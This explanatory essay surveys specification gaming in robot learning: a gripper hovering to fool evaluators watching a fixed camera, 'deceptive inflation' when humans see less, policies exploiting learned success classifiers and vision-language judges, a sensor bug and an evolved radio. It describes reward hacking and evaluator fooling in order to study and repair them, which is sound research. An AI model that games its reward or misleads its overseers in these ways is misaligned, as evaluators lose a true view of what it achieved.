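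Two other features of the method could make the error last, although nobody has reported checking either in the grasping task. First, Christiano and colleagues fit several reward models, three in most experiments, and ask people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. If evaluators consistently approve of false grasps, the predictions will converge, and the program will be less likely to show people such clips again. Second, when both clips in a pair show a false grasp, the evaluator will presumably choose the one that looks more like a real grasp, so the comparisons may reward more convincing fakes.

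### Where the difference was lost

In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model and the evaluator did not receive the same information. The evaluator saw video. The reward model received the robot's observations and actions, and the observations were numerical features of the simulated robot's state. (In the Atari games both worked from the screen.)

If the researchers set up the grasping task in the same way, the reward model probably received numbers from which the distance between hand and object could be calculated. This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up for grasping. The reward model would then have had the depth information that the camera image lacked, but the evaluators' answers would not have trained it to use that information. It was trained to predict their approval, which depended on whether the hand lined up with the object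 in the camera's view. A network given the coordinates can learn to detect that alignment quite accurately, and it then rewards the robot for placing its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object.

The repair depends on what input the reward model received. If it received the coordinates, giving the evaluators a better view would be enough, since their corrected answers would teach the model to use the distance. If it received only the camera's image, the model would need the better view as well. Lines drawn in the scene could help in both cases, because they appear in any image of it.

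*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the same mismatch in general terms. When the reward model receives the full record of the agent's behaviour but something obstructs the human's view, training leads to "deceptive inflation", in which the agent's performance looks better than it is. For the simplest case, where the only difference is that the human sees less, the paper proposes giving the reward model only what the human saw while it learns from the human's answers, so that it would learn to predict each judgement from the evidence the person used.

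### Whether the robot tricked anyone

OpenAI wrote that its system can produce policies that "trick the evaluators". Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". Dharna and colleagues go further, introducing the case by saying that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees".

These words have some justification. The evaluators mistook hovering for grasping, and the robot kept hovering because they rewarded it as a grasp. Their false belief therefore helps explain what the robot learned, which makes the case different from an accident that happened to mislead someone.

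In ordinary speech, a person who tricks somebody is trying to change what they believe, but the record contains no sign that the policy represented the evaluators. It didn't even need to represent the camera. When a camera stays in one place, the space between it and the object is always on the same side of the object. Holding the hand 10 centimetres to that side is enough to produce the illusion of a grasp. Training would keep this behaviour because it scored well, whether or not the network represented a viewer.

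Dharna and colleagues give much the same account of another case in their collection, in which agents in the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal. The researchers comment that the agents did not know this was undesirable and were simply maximising the feedback they got. They don't explain why the gripper should be described differently.

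The theory also doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses agents trained on human feedback when the human sees only part of what happened. In its examples, an agent using a computer terminal has to install two software packages and can hide the error messages if an installation fails. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, the agent gets a good mark and hiding errors becomes the best policy. An evaluator who is too suspicious leads the agent to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read, only to avoid being underrated. A grasping robot with very distrustful evaluators might similarly waste time turning each object towards the camera.

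*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates a result from this work that fits the gripper exactly. Write the score that evaluators give a policy as its true score plus an error:

*observed score = true score + evaluation error*

If a policy has the highest observed score but its true score is *L* below that of the best available policy, then its error must exceed the better policy's error by at least *L*. This is true regardless of what the agent wants or knows. It is the same measurement gap as before, with human judgement as the instrument. In the example above, the robot that hovered had a true score of zero, so all 20 of its points came from error.

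To test whether a policy had learned more than a fixed offset, researchers could train it with the camera in many positions, giving it the camera's location each time, and then move the camera somewhere new. If the hand followed the new line of sight, the policy would have learned something about viewpoints, though not necessarily about beliefs. If the hand went to one of its old places, the simpler rule would be the better description. No one has published such a test, and until someone runs one, selection by approval explains everything OpenAI reported.

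### What the white lines repaired

OpenAI says only that the lines made it easier to estimate depth. If they marked fixed positions on the platform, geometry shows how they would help. Suppose the camera looks horizontally from a height *H* above the platform. A point on the platform at distance *Z* appears *fH/Z* below the middle of the image, so nearer points appear lower. With lines marking the surface, a viewer can read off the distance of anything that rests on it.

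A hovering hand is harder to locate. At height *h* above the platform, it appears *f(H − h)/Z* below the middle of the image, the same position as a platform point at distance *ZH/(H − h)*. If the camera is 1 metre up, a hand that is half a metre up and 1 metre away lines up with a spot on the platform 2 metres away. An evaluator could therefore use the lines to locate the object well, but would need another cue to locate the hand, such as a shadow falling across the lines or the way the hand covers them as it moves. The lines would add evidence that the plain scene lacked, but the evaluator would have to pay attention and interpret it.

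OpenAI's fix comes closer to a repair-and-retrain test than anything reported about the Roomba. The word "addressed" suggests that the false grasps stopped being rewarded. Since the lines were there to help evaluators, this supports the view that poor depth information had caused the behaviour. It is unclear whether the robot then learned to grasp or only stopped hovering, and whether the researchers changed anything else at the same time.

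A front view hides more than depth. A hand can touch an object without gripping it, or grip it too weakly to lift it, and fingers on the far side are out of sight. White lines don't help with any of these problems. A more general remedy is to judge the grasp by what happens next. If the task requires the robot to lift the object and the clip includes the lift, a viewer can spot a false grasp because the hand rises while the object stays where it was.

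Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. The researchers suspect that their human-trained agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert because short clips were confusing.

Researchers still train robots on comparisons, but some now object to asking for a single overall verdict. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that one binary choice forces people to combine several judgements into one, which makes the supervision ambiguous in long tasks.

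Asking evaluators separately whether the hand is holding the object would at least prompt them to check, but the image would still lack depth information.

### Automated judges with a blocked view

Many robotics researchers have since replaced the human evaluator with a neural network that takes in images and a task description, but the camera problem remains. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such networks on 1,117 videos of real robots working on 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. They labelled each view by whether it showed enough to judge the task, and over a third of the single views did not.

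One test used the same moments of the same execution and changed only the camera. Each judge had to decide, second by second, whether the task had moved forwards or backwards. The score runs from 0 to 1, weights the two directions equally, and penalises both missed changes and false alarms. Nearly every judge did worse with the poorer view. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, fell from 0.618 to 0.557, and RynnValue-4B, a specialised one, fell from 0.572 to 0.450.

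When a view showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared two images at a time still reported progress. None of the 27 could report that the evidence was insufficient, whereas the evaluators in 2017 had a "can't tell" button. Liang and colleagues argue that an unseen state needs its own output and its own score. The 60 discarded answers show why the score matters, because if training ignores abstentions, the judges that were fooled determine the reward.

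Extra cameras helped when the system could take each view as a separate input. For all five systems tested this way, a poor main view plus two other cameras beat a good main view alone. Another judge, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports a similar benefit for its own judge, which sorted 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk into successes, partial successes and failures. It was right 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several, which cuts the error rate by more than half. The paper attributes the gain to the extra views, which can confirm progress when one is blocked.

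*AnyviewMeter* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from combining cameras. Its three tasks included picking up a cup, filmed by a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. A judge using either camera alone ranked moments by progress with an agreement of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and averaging the two cameras raised this to 0.869. The footage came from demonstrations, in which the robot had not been trained to block the camera's view.

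These tests all apply automated judges to recorded behaviour, so they measure how much a view hides, not how often a robot learns to exploit it. Training against a judge moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, including positions that are rare in demonstrations, so a second camera is likely to help more during training than ordinary footage suggests.

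## Success judged by a trained image classifier

A goal classifier is a network trained to determine from an image whether a task is finished. It can replace a human evaluator, with its estimate of success used as the reward. The network can misclassify an image even when the camera shows everything that matters, and a policy trained on this reward can learn to produce images that the network wrongly classifies as successes.

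### How example images become a reward

A camera supplies images but no reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that writing the reward by hand requires either adding sensors to the scene or building the perception system that learning from images was meant to make unnecessary. It is much easier to arrange the scene as it should look when the task is done and photograph it.

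Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, describe the simplest way to use such photographs. A person supplies examples of success, called positives, and a robot moving at random supplies an equal number of negatives. For each image the network computes a score *z* and converts it into a probability of success:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Training pushes *p* towards 1 on the positives and towards 0 on the negatives. The researchers then leave the network fixed and use its output to train the policy. In Fu and colleagues' framework, the reward is log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and strongly negative when *p* is close to 0.

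They also distinguish two ways of scoring an episode. One asks for success at every step and adds up the values of log *p*. The other asks for success at least once, so the value at any step is

*log(p + (1 − p) × chance of success later)*

For instance, if *p* is 0.2 now and the later chance is 0.5, the value is log 0.6. The second version suits tasks like pushing an object to a mark, where finishing once is enough. But it is easier to fool, because a single image that wrongly gets a *p* of 1 gives log 1 = 0, the best possible value, whatever the robot does afterwards. Under the first version, the robot would have to keep producing misleading images until the episode ended.

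### The green object and the red marker

The best-known exploit of a goal classifier appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits it to Singh (2019), a Berkeley researcher and one of Fu's co-authors. A robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved its arm "in a peculiar way", and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the task was not done. Singh attributes the error to the classifier not having been trained on this kind of negative example.

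The entry links to an animation but gives no training settings, number of runs or failure rate. It also does not specify whether the robot was physical or simulated. The animation's file name refers to the PR2, a two-armed research robot, but Fu and colleagues had used a simulated arm for a similar pushing task, so the clip could show a simulation.

Singh's explanation is easy to reconstruct with invented numbers. In the success images the object is on the marker, and the arm is probably where a push would leave it. In the random images neither is true. A network can separate the two sets by looking at the object, the arm or both, and nothing in the images favours one over the others. Suppose it settles on

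*z = 4 × (object on marker) + 4 × (arm looks like the end of a push) − 4*

A real success has a value of 1 for both the object term and the arm term, so *z* is 4 and *p* is 0.98. A random image has 0 for both, so *p* is 0.02. The classifier is right about every image it was trained on. But suppose the robot leaves the object alone and finds a pose that exaggerates whatever the network learned about the arm, so that the object term is 0 and the arm term is 2. Then *z* is again 4 and *p* is 0.98, which a display with one decimal place would show as 1.0.

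Testing the classifier beforehand would probably not have revealed this. If one random image in 10,000 fools it, it scores 99.99% on random images. But a policy that comes across the misleading pose earns a high reward there, and training makes it return until most of its images fool the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on random images then no longer matters.

The gripper's evaluators lacked depth information, so a better view helped. In this case, a person looking at the same image could presumably have seen that the object wasn't on the marker. A second camera might make the exploit harder, but the classifier would still need to learn which part of the image matters.

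### Training on the policy's own failures

Fu and colleagues had published a repair in 2018, before Singh reported the case. They keep training the classifier while the policy learns:

1. A person supplies examples of the finished task, which serve as positives.
2. The policy acts, and the system records the states or images it reaches.
3. The classifier trains to separate the examples from these recordings, all of which count as negatives.
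4. The policy trains on the updated classifier, and the process returns to step 2.

If the policy finds a pose that fools the classifier, step 3 adds pictures of that pose to the negative examples, and the reward for that pose drops.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* adds human feedback. The robot occasionally shows its user an image, and the user labels whether the task is finished. The robot chooses images to which the classifier gives a high probability of success, because mistakes on those images do the most damage. The user labels only a tiny fraction of the images the robot sees. Physical robots trained this way learned to arrange objects, place books and drape cloth in 1 to 4 hours of practice.

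Fu and colleagues compared their version, which does not use the questions, with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point 3 metres away, and in another, an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The figures are average final distances from the goal over five trials, for the version in which the goal is success at every step.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Classifier retrained on the policy's states | True success signal |
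|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The retrained classifier worked better than the true reward signal on two tasks. The true signal was 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else, so it gave no indication of progress to a robot far from the goal, while the classifier's output tended to rise as the robot got closer.

These results support the repair, but they don't show how often the fixed classifier failed because the policy exploited it, since the table gives distances without the classifier's scores. An ant that ends up 2.71 metres from its goal may have found a pose that the classifier overrates, or it may have received almost the same reward everywhere and learned nothing.

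### When real successes count as failures

Step 3 labels everything the policy does as a failure, even when it succeeds. Successes are rare early in training, but as the policy learns the task, more and more of the classifier's negative examples show the finished task.

A short calculation shows how much harm this does. Take some particular kind of picture, and let *g* be its share of the examples and *q* its share of the policy's images. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, the most accurate output it can give is

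*g / (g + q)*

Suppose all successes look alike, so that *g* is 1 for a picture of success. The classifier's output for that picture should be 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when a tenth of the policy's images show success, 0.67 when half do, and 0.5 when all do. A picture that is wrongly classified as a success but resembles none of the examples has a *g* of 0, so its score should fall to 0. The finished task therefore keeps the highest score, even though that score drops to 0.5 under a perfect policy.

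Fu and colleagues' theory allows for this decline. They build the policy's own probability of choosing an action, π, into the classifier, whose output *D* has the form

*D = p_θ / (p_θ + π)*

where *p_θ* is the part that learns what success looks like. The reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*) then works out as log *p_θ* − log π, so the policy earns less for things it already does often. It ends up imitating the spread of the examples, where an ordinary learner would repeat whichever success scored highest.

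A success that looks unlike most of the examples is a bigger problem. If the robot finishes with its arm on the left in 1% of the examples but in 30% of its own attempts, the formula gives 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03, so the classifier marks a completed task as a near-certain failure. The user can correct this if the robot asks about a picture of that outcome. But many unlabelled pictures of the same scene remain among the negatives, so the correction works only if training gives the user's few answers enough weight.

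### "Delusions" on a real robot arm

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem on a physical robot, a Sawyer arm that DeepMind researchers trained to lift and stack blocks and to lift a cloth. People watched recordings of the robot and drew a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close it was to finishing. The researchers then trained a network to rank the moments within a recording in the same order as the curve. Moments where the curve rose above 0.85 counted as successes, and the network was trained to score these above 0.9 and all others below 0.7.

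The network then scored a large archive of recordings, and the policy learned from the archive without moving the robot. When the researchers ran early policies on the real arm, they found that these "often exploit 'delusions'", meaning high rewards that the network gave to undesired behaviour. An annotator drew new curves for some of the episodes where this happened, and the researchers retrained the network on them and then trained a new policy. They usually went through this cycle two or three times for each task.

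The policies learned which actions led to high scores from recordings, without trial and error on the robot. The network's errors on the recorded images were enough to mislead them, so a policy can learn to exploit a faulty classifier without live practice against it.

The final policies lifted a block in 80% of trials and stacked one on another in 60%, under normal conditions and with a human operator judging success. The correction cycle may explain much of this success, but each new policy also had more recordings to learn from, and the researchers didn't separate the two effects. They report that the delusions happened "often" but give no rate.

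Because people decide which of the robot's images show failure, this method avoids marking real successes as negative, but it takes more labour. The stacking task required 1,201 annotated episodes, accumulated over several rounds. In a smaller experiment, where the robot learned to insert a USB key, an annotator corrected the reward while the policy was training. This required 100 annotated demonstrations and about 65 further reward curves, and the robot's success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

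Google's *MT-Opt* (2021) trained robots on many tasks and used a single network to judge success in all of them. Users without technical training supplied the first images of success. *MT-Opt* explains that more labels may be necessary once a robot starts practising and reaches states that the network misjudges, and the team eventually labelled about 5,000 images per task. This is evidence that the network was inaccurate in new situations, not that a policy learned to exploit its errors, although the remedy for exploitation is much the same.

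### General models as judges

Each of these classifiers had to be trained on images of its own task. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, need only a written instruction for each task, but they also make errors.

*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, which rated recordings of real robots from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to a recording that ended with the robot holding a toy monkey above a towel without clearly having put it down. It gave a 2 to a recording in which the robot pulled a drawer open as instructed. Such errors can reward the wrong behaviour or weaken the signal for the right one. *RoboReward* also reports them during reinforcement learning, but its examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

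A stricter threshold reduces false positives in recorded data. *VLAW* (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge 16-frame videos and found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic. It then counted a video as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which significantly reduced false positives. But a stricter threshold can't recover successes that the model misses, and it offers little protection if the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The classifier in the green-object case, for example, reported 1.0, which would have passed any threshold.

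Two papers describe policies that exploited trained models used to judge success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a general model that had been given no examples of the task. The model often signaled success too early. Its predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task according to the environment's own reward.

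*SOLE-R1* (2026) compared several judges by plotting the success each one perceived against true success. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the main failure was high perceived success with low true success, because the policies had found behaviour that raised predicted progress without solving the task. With the paper's own model, which was trained for the job, perceived success was more often low as well when a policy failed. The model usually rated unfinished tasks as unfinished, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from.

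All the models *SOLE-R1* examined missed brief events, misjudged objects that the camera only partly showed, and gave moderate scores when objects were close together or lined up but the task was unfinished. The last mistake has also occurred in video games. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists three Atari agents from 2018 that exploited learned rewards for near misses, including one that fired shots that barely missed a spider.

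### A judge that ignores which drawer

Checking true success will reveal a policy that never completes its task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that this check does not reveal, because true success rises along with the exploitation.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started with a policy that had learned the task by supervised training. From it, they trained one set of policies on scores from Robometer, a published model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a video, and another set on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and didn't complete the task. They then ran some of the policies on a real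 Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table. The table's figures are percentages of attempts.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
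| Robometer, repaired | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer improved the success rate but also increased the share of wrong-drawer failures, which rose by 10.9 percentage points in simulation and nearly tripled on the real arm. Training on true completion raised success without a clear increase in these failures. On the real arm, the gap between the two rewards was 14.2 points, but its size is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25). A second judge, RoboReward-8B, produced a similar rise in wrong-drawer failures in simulation.

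Luo and colleagues ran a clean test of the reward's effect, which the vacuum and gripper cases lacked. They replaced the classifier that judged success, trained again from the same starting point and got a different policy. They also repeated each kind of training several times, so the comparison shows that the reward caused the increase.

The cameras showed which drawer had moved, but Robometer made little use of this information. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Robometer's developers published a training method that ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On one set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

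A judge's accuracy is usually measured by how often it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer did this 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and in most of the others the robot had made little progress, so they were easy to score low.

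Those easy failures also explain why both outcomes grew. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving too far from where it started. With such a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

*e^(reward / β)*

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under mild training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average of all attempts.

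On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would get a weight of 3.6, wrong-drawer failures 3.4 and other failures 1.4. Successes would then grow from 17% of attempts to 30%, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what Luo and colleagues measured. In this calculation, both groups grow because they score higher than the other failures, even though wrong-drawer failures score slightly lower than successes.

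A team can apply the same reasoning before training by running the initial policy, labeling each attempt, and checking whether the judge scores wrong-object failures higher than the attempts they would replace. Luo and colleagues tried this in nine studies. They made seven of the nine predictions before training, and all nine were correct.

The clearest result came from a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks with a near-red decoy in the second position, but not with the two cubes swapped. They also predicted no increase if the decoy stayed in the second position but training mixed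 near-red decoys with blue ones. With a blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on the cube than on its position, so stacking the target scored higher across the mixture as a whole. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

Their fix uses the simulator to change the video that Robometer scores. After each attempt, it puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started, renders the video again and runs Robometer on the new version. A robot that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. On the stacking task, this eliminated stacks that used the wrong cube and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

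A simulator that can put a drawer back can also report which drawer is open, and training on that information worked just as well. The fix is therefore most useful when nobody has written a success test for the task but the instruction makes clear which objects should move.

The check before training catches fewer kinds of failure than retraining on the policy's own images, because it can only detect failures that the initial policy already makes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training creates new behaviour. If the odd arm movement in the green-object case appeared only after the robot had practised, the check would have missed it. Continually retraining the classifier on the policy's latest images would eventually have added that movement to its negative examples.

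## Sensors triggered by the wrong cause

The vacuum's bumper missed collisions because it had no switch at the back. A sensor can also fail in the opposite way, by triggering when the event it is meant to detect has not happened. An agent that finds another way to trigger such a sensor can collect the reward without producing the event.

### A door that stayed open without the key

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) introduces eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, where an agent handles objects to reach a large apple. In Wall Sensor Stack, the agent starts in a small room with two movable blocks and a sensor on the wall. The apple is in the next room, and the door between them stays open only while a block touches the sensor. The agent can open the door by holding a block against the sensor, but it has to leave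 the block behind to walk through. The intended solution is to stack the blocks so that one keeps touching the sensor after the agent lets go.

The agent sees the room in first-person images of 96 by 72 pixels and chooses among 46 actions. It receives no reward until it collects the apple, even if it has built half the stack. An otherwise identical agent that learned without demonstrations received no reward on any of the eight tasks.

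Three people therefore recorded 100 demonstrations of the task with a keyboard and mouse. Gulcehre and colleagues report that the players solved it by stacking, as intended. Their average reward was 8.6. An apple appears to be worth 10, based on figures for another task, so about 86 of the 100 attempts probably succeeded.

The trained agent, R2D3, found a different solution. It could press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block stopped touching it, then go through the open door and take the apple. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the environment but do not explain the bug.

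In the main experiment, R2D3 trained on this task five times from different random starting points. One run learned to collect the apple quickly, and the other four learned nothing. The paper's appendix reports "superhuman scores" on the task, presumably from the one successful run.

The researchers then fixed the bug and verified that the agent could learn to stack the blocks. This is close to a clean test, which nobody reported for the vacuum. But the paper describes the retraining in one sentence and gives no learning curve or number of runs.

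This sensor only controlled access to the apple, whereas the earlier instruments produced the reward themselves. After the false contact reading, the agent collected the apple, so the reward was correct even though the agent had skipped the task. A log of rewards would look the same for both methods, so someone would have to watch the agent or check the block's position to tell them apart.

### Why the demonstrations did not prevent the exploit

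R2D3 learns from human demonstrations but does not penalise the agent for departing from them. It keeps two stores of experience, one filled by people and one by the agent. It draws each training example from the human store with a fixed probability, called the demo ratio, and otherwise from the agent's store. For both kinds of example, it estimates how much reward follows each action and prefers the action with the highest estimate.

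The demonstrations were also a tiny part of the training data. The best demo ratio for this task was 1/256. R2D3 trains on batches of 32 short sequences, so on average only one sequence in every eight batches came from a human.

The learner can discover from these sequences that stacking leads to an apple, but they contain no evidence that pressing the block is wrong, because nobody tried it. Once the agent happens to press a block in the right way and reaches the apple, the learner compares the two methods only by their reward and how long they take. R2D3 multiplies a future reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. If stacking takes 260 steps and pressing takes 160, an apple with a reward of 10 is worth about 4.6 at the start of the episode by stacking and 6.2 by pressing.

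The demonstrations may have helped the agent find the bug. In two of the other tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues found that agents trained with demonstrations handled the relevant objects much more than agents trained without them, even before they could complete the task reliably. If the same happened here, R2D3 repeatedly carried blocks to the sensor and pressed them against it at slightly different angles. The human demonstrators played for about 52,000 frames, whereas the researchers ran 256 copies of the agent for at least 10 billion steps. The agent could easily have encountered an error that depends on precise pressure even if the demonstrators missed it.

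Pure imitation would have been less likely to produce the exploit. The researchers also tried behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce people's actions and ignores reward, so its training did not favour pressing. But it never earned a reward on this task. A penalty for departing from the demonstrations might have been a compromise, though it would also have prevented some legitimate improvements. For example, in a task where the agent has to knock a ball off a stand with a stick, people found it awkward to turn the stick with their controls, and R2D3 became much more efficient than they were.

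### An oscillator that was a radio

In the second case, which involved physical electronics, the wrong cause came from outside the apparatus. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, so Layzell wanted a circuit without them.

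Layzell had built a board on which a computer could assemble circuits automatically. The board had about 1,500 electronic switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). The switches connected plug-in components, in this case ten transistors, and the computer could set all the switches in less than a millisecond. It tested each circuit on the board and bred new switch settings from those of the best circuits, much as Floreano and Mondada had bred controllers for the Khepera.

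The measuring equipment converted the output's frequency into a voltage that the computer could read, as long as the signal was stronger than 10 millivolts. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

*fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)*

Here *a* is the average strength of the output and *f* its average frequency. The computer took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, and *f_min* and *f_max* are the lowest and highest frequencies among them. The constant *k* converts frequency to volts so that the target frequency equals 3 volts. For a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal, the second term is therefore 3. For a 20 kHz signal whose lowest reading is 90% of its highest, it is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.2.

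Only *a* counted below 60 Hz. Bird and Layzell chose this cutoff to exclude hum from the mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz in Britain, so they had anticipated one outside signal that could be mistaken for oscillation.

Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so preliminary trials that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore included the term *a*, which rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. This favoured amplifiers, which don't need to generate the signal themselves.

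Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes over time, showed signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the radio signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. They do not say how many circuits did this.

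A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, so that it does not drain the faint signal. Bird and Layzell traced both to the board, whose printed metal tracks acted as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. As confirmation of the high impedance, they report that in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high when a person brought a hand close, and fell if the person was earthed.

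The hand effect supports the claim about the input but does not show that the PCs were the source. Bird and Layzell introduce the radio explanation with "It seems" and report no test with the PCs switched off or moved away. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes a report that the researchers identified the aerial "after exhaustive testing". The report also quotes Bird's guess that one key mutation probably allowed the circuit to pick up radio frequencies. The explanation is still a good inference from the weak, unsteady signals and the sensitive input.

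### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

Bird and Layzell changed the surroundings of other circuits from the same line of experiments. Some working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When the computer set up the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches closed in the original order. The researchers suspect it needed an initial electrical charge that only this order produced.

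In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to examine them. The oscilloscope gave the current a path to ground, and the circuits failed when he unplugged it. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation. The equivalent test for the radio would have been to switch off the PCs and then replace their signal with one from a generator.

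The circuits that depended on the soldering iron or the oscilloscope did oscillate, though only under narrow conditions. In the radio case, the equipment also measured a real signal at the output. The error was assuming that the circuit had generated it.

Bird and Layzell present the radio as only the second device to have constructed a new kind of sensor for itself, rather than as a failure. The first was an electrochemical device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958 and trained to distinguish two tones. Their description of the radio is fair, because the circuit had become sensitive to something nobody had designed it to detect. It was still useless as an oscillator, since its output depended on other machines in the room.

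### A robot dog that fell forwards

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged A1 robot to walk in about 20 minutes, without any practice in simulation. The reward depended mainly on forward speed. In early experiments, the researchers measured that speed along the robot's own body, and the robot exploited the measurement by diving forwards onto its head.

The geometry explains why this paid. If the body tips nose-down by an angle θ while it moves forwards at speed *u* and downwards at speed *w*, its speed along its own length is

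*v = u cos θ + w sin θ*

On a level robot, θ is 0 and *v* is the walking speed. At a tilt of 30 degrees, a robot that drops straight down at 1 metre per second has a *v* of 0.5. The measurement is accurate, but falling now contributes to it. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a similar case from a 1994 simulation, in which creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over.

Smith and colleagues fixed the problem by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground plane. This changed how the reward used the measurement and did not require a better speed sensor, so the case is closer to the flipped Lego block than to the key that was no longer touching the wall. The paper describes the episode in two sentences and does not count the dives, but the people who ran the robot report it first-hand, and their explanation follows from the geometry.

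People sometimes had to lift the robot and move it back into the training area. The reward was also zero whenever the robot's feet detected no contact with the ground, so that it earned nothing for being carried forwards.

For outdoor training, the robot had to estimate its speed with its own instruments, combining measured acceleration with the speed implied by its leg movements. Smith and colleagues found that this estimate was much less accurate than a virtual-reality tracking system and consistently too low. The robot learned to walk anyway, probably because the estimate was still higher for faster gaits than for slower ones.

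The same difficulty remains in more recent work. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained another four-legged robot in eight minutes, with its estimated speed as the main reward. The robot had no contact sensors in its feet, so the calculation assumed that all four feet were always on the ground, which made the estimate systematically low. When the speed was estimated from acceleration alone, it drifted away from the true speed after a few seconds.

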